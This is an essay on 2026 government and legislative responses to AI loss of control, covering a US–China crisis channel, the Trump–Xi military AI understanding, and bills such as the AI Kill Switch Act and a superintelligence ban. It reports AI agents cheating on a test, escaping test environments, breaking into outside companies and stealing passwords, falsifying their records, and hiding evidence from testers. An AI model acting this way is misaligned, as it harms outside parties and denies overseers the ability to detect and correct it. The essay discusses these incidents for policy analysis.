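Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank while trying to cheat on a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese investigators would see an attack from American computers and might blame American intelligence. If the US government could quickly explain what had happened and which passwords the agents had stolen, the bank could lock the agents out and the Chinese government would have less reason to retaliate.

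This could prevent a serious misunderstanding, but the US government can report only what it knows. OpenAI took weeks to understand how serious its problem was, and the government would have depended on OpenAI to tell it. Survey respondents repeatedly said that the government lacked the independent capacity to test AI systems. For a hotline between two governments to work, companies need to report to each government faster and more reliably.

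Beijing would also have to believe the warning. A state that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to blame a runaway agent, so an honest warning might look like an excuse. The state making the call might also hesitate, because admitting that it had lost control of its most advanced system would reveal a weakness. By Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's reasoning, it would also give the rival a strong motive to sabotage the project.

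Berkowitz said it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November the public still did not know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A threshold that covered only deaths or physical damage would have excluded all of the summer's incidents, yet early failures like these are the ones the two countries could learn from with the least harm.

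### What came out of Shenzhen

The next session of the dialogue was due by November. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when it would take place, and the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November Bessent said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported.

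Trump and Xi met on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session. The main result Bessent reported the next day was an understanding about military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says both leaders want people to "always be involved" when AI makes military decisions and do not want AI to take major military actions on its own.

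The understanding goes beyond the one Xi reached with President Joe Biden in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But under Bessent's wording, a person could count as "involved" in a decision just by pressing a button when the computer recommends it. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack, which AI agents are already good at, would count as a major military action. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

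Keeping a person involved in decisions is a sensible rule for weapons that might make mistakes, but it gives much less protection against an AI that can mislead that person. In Ben Zweibelson's story about 2030, American officials make the fatal decision themselves after their AGI urges them to. The rule would not have prevented the incidents of 2026, because they did not happen during military operations.

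The exchange of testing methods would be more useful against misalignment, if it happens. Including the tests themselves as well as their results would help, since some of the models escaped from their developers' test environments before release. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How Chinese and British officials describe the danger

At Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi's wording is broader than Bessent's account because it also covers civilian AI.

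Chinese officials had described loss of control in more detail two years earlier. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024, lists the risk that future AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. Rendall and colleagues make a similar argument. The framework places this risk among the ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. A second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

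The framework is guidance and does not show how much China would give up to avoid the danger. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" can also mean that a system does not depend on foreign suppliers. As in Aschenbrenner's writing, a demand for control can therefore be about who owns the technology as well as whether it follows instructions.

The British government described both the sudden and the gradual path in a discussion paper for its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. It wrote that people might hand over important decisions to AI under economic and geopolitical pressure, and that some experts feared future systems would seek influence and reduce human control. It added that other experts disputed this. The paper is clearer than most official documents because it treats these two possibilities separately.

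In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, which are risks of misuse rather than misalignment, but the institute continued to work on keeping AI under human control. In July 2025 it announced an international project to fund alignment research, and its investigation of Mythos 5 addresses a model's disregard for its limits more directly than anything in the American plan. The new name therefore reflects how ministers wanted to present the institute more than a change in its research.

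### A race with a hotline

Governments were already describing AI as a shared danger in November 2023, when the United States, China and Britain signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In 2025 the American executive branch began to describe AI more as a prize to be won, but in autumn 2026 it partly returned to describing it as a shared danger. It now says publicly that AI incidents could endanger both the United States and China, and that people must remain in command.

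The United States and China are still competing over AI. Three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department took further steps to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. The United States also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement, Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of all humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groups, as China News Service reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). China has an obvious interest in saying so, because such groups leave it out.

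Countries can share a warning system while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. The hotline was still useful because each side controlled its own missiles, and the main danger was that one government would misread the other. An escaped AI could also cause that kind of misunderstanding, and the new channel could help most in that case, but it would do little about an AI that neither government could stop.

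To make the danger-to-builder view their official position, leaders would have to say that their own most advanced project might be the threat and accept some limit on it for that reason. Xi's words are compatible with that view but do not commit China to any limit. Bessent came close when he spoke of testing models before release, but after Shenzhen he told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

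That worry about misuse is reasonable, but it treats the other country as the source of the danger. By then, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into real companies' systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a *WIRED* report that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had also escaped its test environment.

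## How legislators have responded to warnings about losing control

American legislators have gone further than the Trump administration in treating AI itself as a possible danger. California law now addresses loss of control, and members of Congress from both parties have sponsored bills that address it, though Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. The sponsors disagree about whether people could still stop a dangerous system once it was built. Some of their colleagues worry mainly about the AI that China builds.

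### What counts as losing control

On 29 September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill lists seven kinds of AI behaviour, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". A system meets the definition if, for example, it breaks its operators' rules, works outside its intended scope or subverts a shutdown mechanism. It also does so if it "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators", which is almost exactly what misalignment means.

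The list is so broad that it would include a chatbot that answers in English when told to use French. But it would also cover the hacking incidents of summer 2026, which stricter definitions miss. The bill's general definition of AI, a standard one in American law, refers to "a given set of human-defined objectives". This wording assumes that humans define the system's objectives, which the government's tests are supposed to check.

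Developers of any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers would not have to pass the tests, but any that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

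Hawley and Blumenthal therefore take seriously the danger that superintelligence poses to the country that builds it, but they leave open the possibility that the government will build it. A president could nationalise a project to stop it or to own it. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse if Congress has not passed it when a new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

California enacted SB 53 on the day the two senators introduced their bill, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents". The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" as one such incident. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if somebody is in imminent danger,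 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The law also makes developers assess "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. One possible cause is a model "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user", as quoted in Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

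California's loss-of-control provision would not cover the summer's incidents, because nobody is known to have been injured in them. A separate provision covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents came closer to meeting this second provision, because they falsified some of their records.

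The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, treats loss of control as a systemic risk. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that this loss does not have to be irreversible. Companies that sign the code have to assess and reduce the risk before anything goes wrong.

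If an AI agent switched off its own monitoring for a weekend and did nothing else, Hawley and Blumenthal would count that as a loss of control. California's loss-of-control provision would not, because nobody was hurt. Under the European code, the answer would depend on whether the developer could still have shut the agent down. California's wording is probably the easiest to apply, but a regulator who learns only of injuries will miss most early warnings.

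### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave up his equity in the company to speak out. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that several current employees backed him. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and Samuel Marks wrote that it "could happen in the next few years".

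These statements are good evidence of what some people at Anthropic believe, and Coxon's sacrifice makes it less likely that he was promoting the company. They are weaker evidence that those people are right, because although Hubinger and Marks know the technology well, nobody has a tested method for predicting human extinction.

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee, which Representative Ted Lieu had also pitched privately to House Democratic leaders. Some members objected that a select committee would intrude on the work of existing committees.

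The ranking Democrat on a House committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Discounting these predictions is reasonable for someone who hears exaggerated claims all day, but it would also lead the lawmaker to dismiss a true warning. The lawmaker supported a select committee, partly because it would spare other committees' staff from learning about AI.

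Wimbish and Dayen (2026) objected from the left in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*. They thought Coxon had set off a "mass panic" in which Congress would make bad policy, and they wanted the government to use existing laws. They also distrusted AI companies that asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown, since coordination could turn the companies into a cartel. The cartel risk is a good reason to have a public body set the pace, but it does not make the warnings false.

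Republican leaders did not hurry to regulate AI. Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a narrow bill on data centres for the House's last four days before a six-week recess and gave no sign of planning anything broader on AI. According to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), he largely deferred to the White House, and on 14 September Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy". Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, doubted that a Congress unable to pass a budget could regulate AI. Hawley was an exception among Republicans, having already opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

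House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said lawmakers needed to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026), but he had not decided whether to support a select committee. One of his staff had built a program, largely with Anthropic's Claude, that followed colleagues' posts and drafted advice. After Coxon's warning, the program recommended "hearings/oversight" instead of a bill (Mesa, *Democrats’ AI Dilemma*, 2026). Jeffries' office said he had not known about the program and had never used its material. Still, an AI system was drafting advice for a party leader on how to respond to warnings about AI, which is a small example of how people might gradually hand over decisions.

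### The kill switch

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

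The bill would not have covered the attack that preceded it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents included an unreleased model and escaped during a test. The exemption for testing makes some sense, because testers need to provoke bad behaviour without reporting every instance. But an agent that breaks into another company's servers has left the test, and Congress could easily limit the exemption to behaviour that stays within the test environment.

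A system would also need to have cost more than $100 million in computing to train and to have earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue requirement would leave out a new model during its first months on sale, when people know least about it. These limits reflect the assumption that the danger comes mainly from widely used products, which Narayanan and Kapoor made in 2025 and later revised.

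A kill switch is useful only if people can still stop the machine and know that they need to. So far they have been able to stop it, but OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach at Hugging Face, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A kill switch would also come too late if the system had already copied itself elsewhere.

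The proposal is compatible with the weapon view, since it resembles the coded locks on nuclear weapons and leaves the owner in charge. That may be partly why it appealed to Moran, who wrote after Coxon's warning that "we need AI to flourish". In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, between the election and the arrival of the new members.

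Common Dreams describes a milder proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 3 September. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish voluntary guidelines for organisations that use AI agents. Like any bill from this Congress, it has until 3 January to pass. The bill fits the general-purpose view, in which the main problem is careless adoption. Guidelines for customers would probably prevent some everyday failures, but they would do little about a system that escapes from its developer.

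### The ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. Sanders argued that it would be irresponsible to let companies make AI more advanced when their own leaders admitted it was escaping their control. He also said no big developer had taken meaningful steps to keep its promise to stop if it could not operate safely. That was too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack.

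The bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also halt work on other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people is the usual threshold for AGI, so the bill would permanently ban something much closer to today's systems than its title suggests. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics",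 such as the capacity to deceive humans. Models have already deceived people in tests, so the bill's scope would depend heavily on how the new department interpreted those words.

The proposal is the clearest example in Congress of the danger-to-builder view. Its sponsors want to ban superintelligence before anyone builds it because they doubt that anyone could control it afterwards. They still allow for some control, since the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built anyway. That would work only if officials found it early enough, but a ban with no plan for violations would be worse.

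The pause would begin without waiting for China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, an objection that reflects the trust dilemma. The bill would make an international ban the aim of American policy, and Sanders urged Trump to work on limits with Xi Jinping. But the day before the sponsors unveiled the bill, Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

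Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to confront the risk, preferred a more measured approach. The bill did not yet have a number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September, and Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass. Like the others, it expires with this Congress.

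### Kokotajlo's testimony

On 30 September Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing at which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, described how people might lose control of AI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to automate AI research itself, and gave them about a 50% chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. If they succeeded, he said, groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face would do the research. People would be like the board of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on the staff to explain what was going on.

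He gave three reasons why misalignment would become harder to notice:

- AI systems increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them.
- Developers can learn less than they used to by reading a model's written reasoning.
- AI is becoming good enough at hacking to hide evidence of what it has done.

Kokotajlo also said that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had apparently received some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. If he is right about testing, the programme that Hawley and Blumenthal propose could end up measuring how well models recognise government tests. Their bill would also give officials access to model weights and training data, so they could look for warning signs inside a model, but nobody knows yet how reliable such signs would be.

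His forecast is more doubtful. "About 50%" is a personal estimate, and agents still fell short in August's case studies of open-ended AI research. But his argument about oversight does not depend on the date. A company that handed its research over to AI in 2035 would still have to rely on AI systems to explain what other AI systems were doing.

Kokotajlo asked Congress for more transparency, and complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, and only briefly. He also wanted the government to make companies use less of their computing power to develop new AI. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for research and development, and he suggested reducing that share to 10%, as an example. The rest could go to customers or safety research. Inspectors could check that share more easily than they could check whether a model is aligned,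 although a company might relabel some of its research as safety work.

This proposal fits the view that AI endangers whoever builds it, but it doesn't require a kill switch that always works or a definition of superintelligence. Congress would still have to deal with China, since Kokotajlo's remarks to the subcommittee were about American companies.

### Letters about China

On 18 September, a week before Trump met Xi, 29 House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to urge AI diplomacy with China. Lieu and Casar, the sponsors of the kill switch and the ban, both signed. The letter called for shared red lines, a crisis channel, limits on the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and talks between American and Chinese researchers, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy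 with China* (2026).

The two governments agreed on such a channel at the summit, but they had been planning talks for months, so the letter probably had little influence. The letter's main examples of danger, a deadly pathogen and a cyberattack on infrastructure, were cases of misuse. A crisis channel would help with those and with an escaped AI, so legislators could support it without agreeing on which danger was more likely.

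On 23 September a congressional hearing examined whether the United States and China could reach a binding and verifiable agreement on catastrophic AI risks. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, then wrote to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology," he told them, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). He asked whether they were developing AI that could improve itself, whether they had kill switches, and whether they would accept independent inspections.

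The companies had already ignored Khanna's request, which had a deadline of 22 September, to join American developers in slowing down. Their silence is weak evidence of how worried they are, because Khanna has no power over them. His new letters also accused them of complicity in human rights abuses and of illicitly copying American models, and few companies would answer such a letter without asking their government first.

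Khanna's letter to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may prove more useful. He asked for one assessment of whether the United States could respond if it lost control of an advanced AI system, and another of how well Xi and the Chinese Communist Party understand catastrophic risks, including misalignment. The second would help Washington judge whether China might match an American pause.

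Khanna's letters were requests that the agencies could decline. He also wanted American intelligence to monitor China's leading AI laboratories. That could help verify an agreement, but Chinese officials would have trouble telling it apart from ordinary spying on a competitor.

### When the danger is a Chinese product

John Moolenaar, who chairs Khanna's committee, was working on a different problem. On 20 November he and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, released a report on American companies that build products with Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), describes an investigation into where the models came from, how they were trained and whether their makers had copied American systems without permission.

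According to The Record, the chairmen recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative. Their concern is reasonable, because a rival state's software could contain hidden flaws or take a company years to replace. But switching suppliers would protect the company only against dangers that come from China. An American model could also be misaligned, and most of the models known to have attacked outsiders in 2026 were American.

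Garbarino's committee had also held the kill-switch bill since July without acting on it. This shows which danger the committee's leadership found time for, but it does not prove that Garbarino opposes the bill, since committees never act on most bills.

### What the midterms changed

Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reported that Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus, planned to release a bill on AI testing and disclosure before the end of the year. On 1 December, he told the industry and the administration, "You're gonna get regulated." Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, so from 3 January they will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills come to a vote, and be able to issue subpoenas.

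In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) estimated the morning after the election that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Trump can still veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

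Hashim expects a strong law early in 2027 that requires the most powerful AI models to be tested and approved, and thinks Trump might sign it after such a heavy defeat. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter rules. Both outcomes are plausible, because Trump has changed his position before. A modest bill on testing or shutdown powers seems much more likely to become law than a ban on superintelligence, because a ban would require him to give up the race he says America is winning.

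Congress could also weaken existing rules. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on transparency, audits and incident reporting, would have stopped states from imposing new obligations in those areas. That could have undermined laws such as California's. Broadband Breakfast reported that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline in November that would let states keep stricter rules, but no new bill text had followed. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

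The select committee was still only a proposal. Its supporters include the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, which cited the danger of automated AI research in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* and urged the House and Senate to create the committee jointly. Subpoenas may matter sooner, since Congress could use them to find out what happened in the incidents that METR was not allowed to investigate. But the latest entries in late November in Hendrix and Jackson's (2026) tracker of planned inquiries, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, were about the chipmaker Nvidia and American export controls, and so were also about what a rival might get.

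### British parliamentarians

By December 2025, nine months before Coxon's warning, more than 100 members of both houses of the British Parliament had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The group ControlAI organised the campaign, and supporters included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. In their statement, they said that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they distinguished it from specialised AI for science and medicine. Their position is close to the danger-to-builder view, since they treat superintelligence as a threat no matter who owns it.

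The British supporters agreed on a short statement, which is easier than agreeing on a bill because they did not have to define superintelligence precisely or set the length of a prison sentence. They also had less power to act on their views, since the government largely controls which bills Parliament passes. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, so the campaigners were partly asking ministers to keep that promise.
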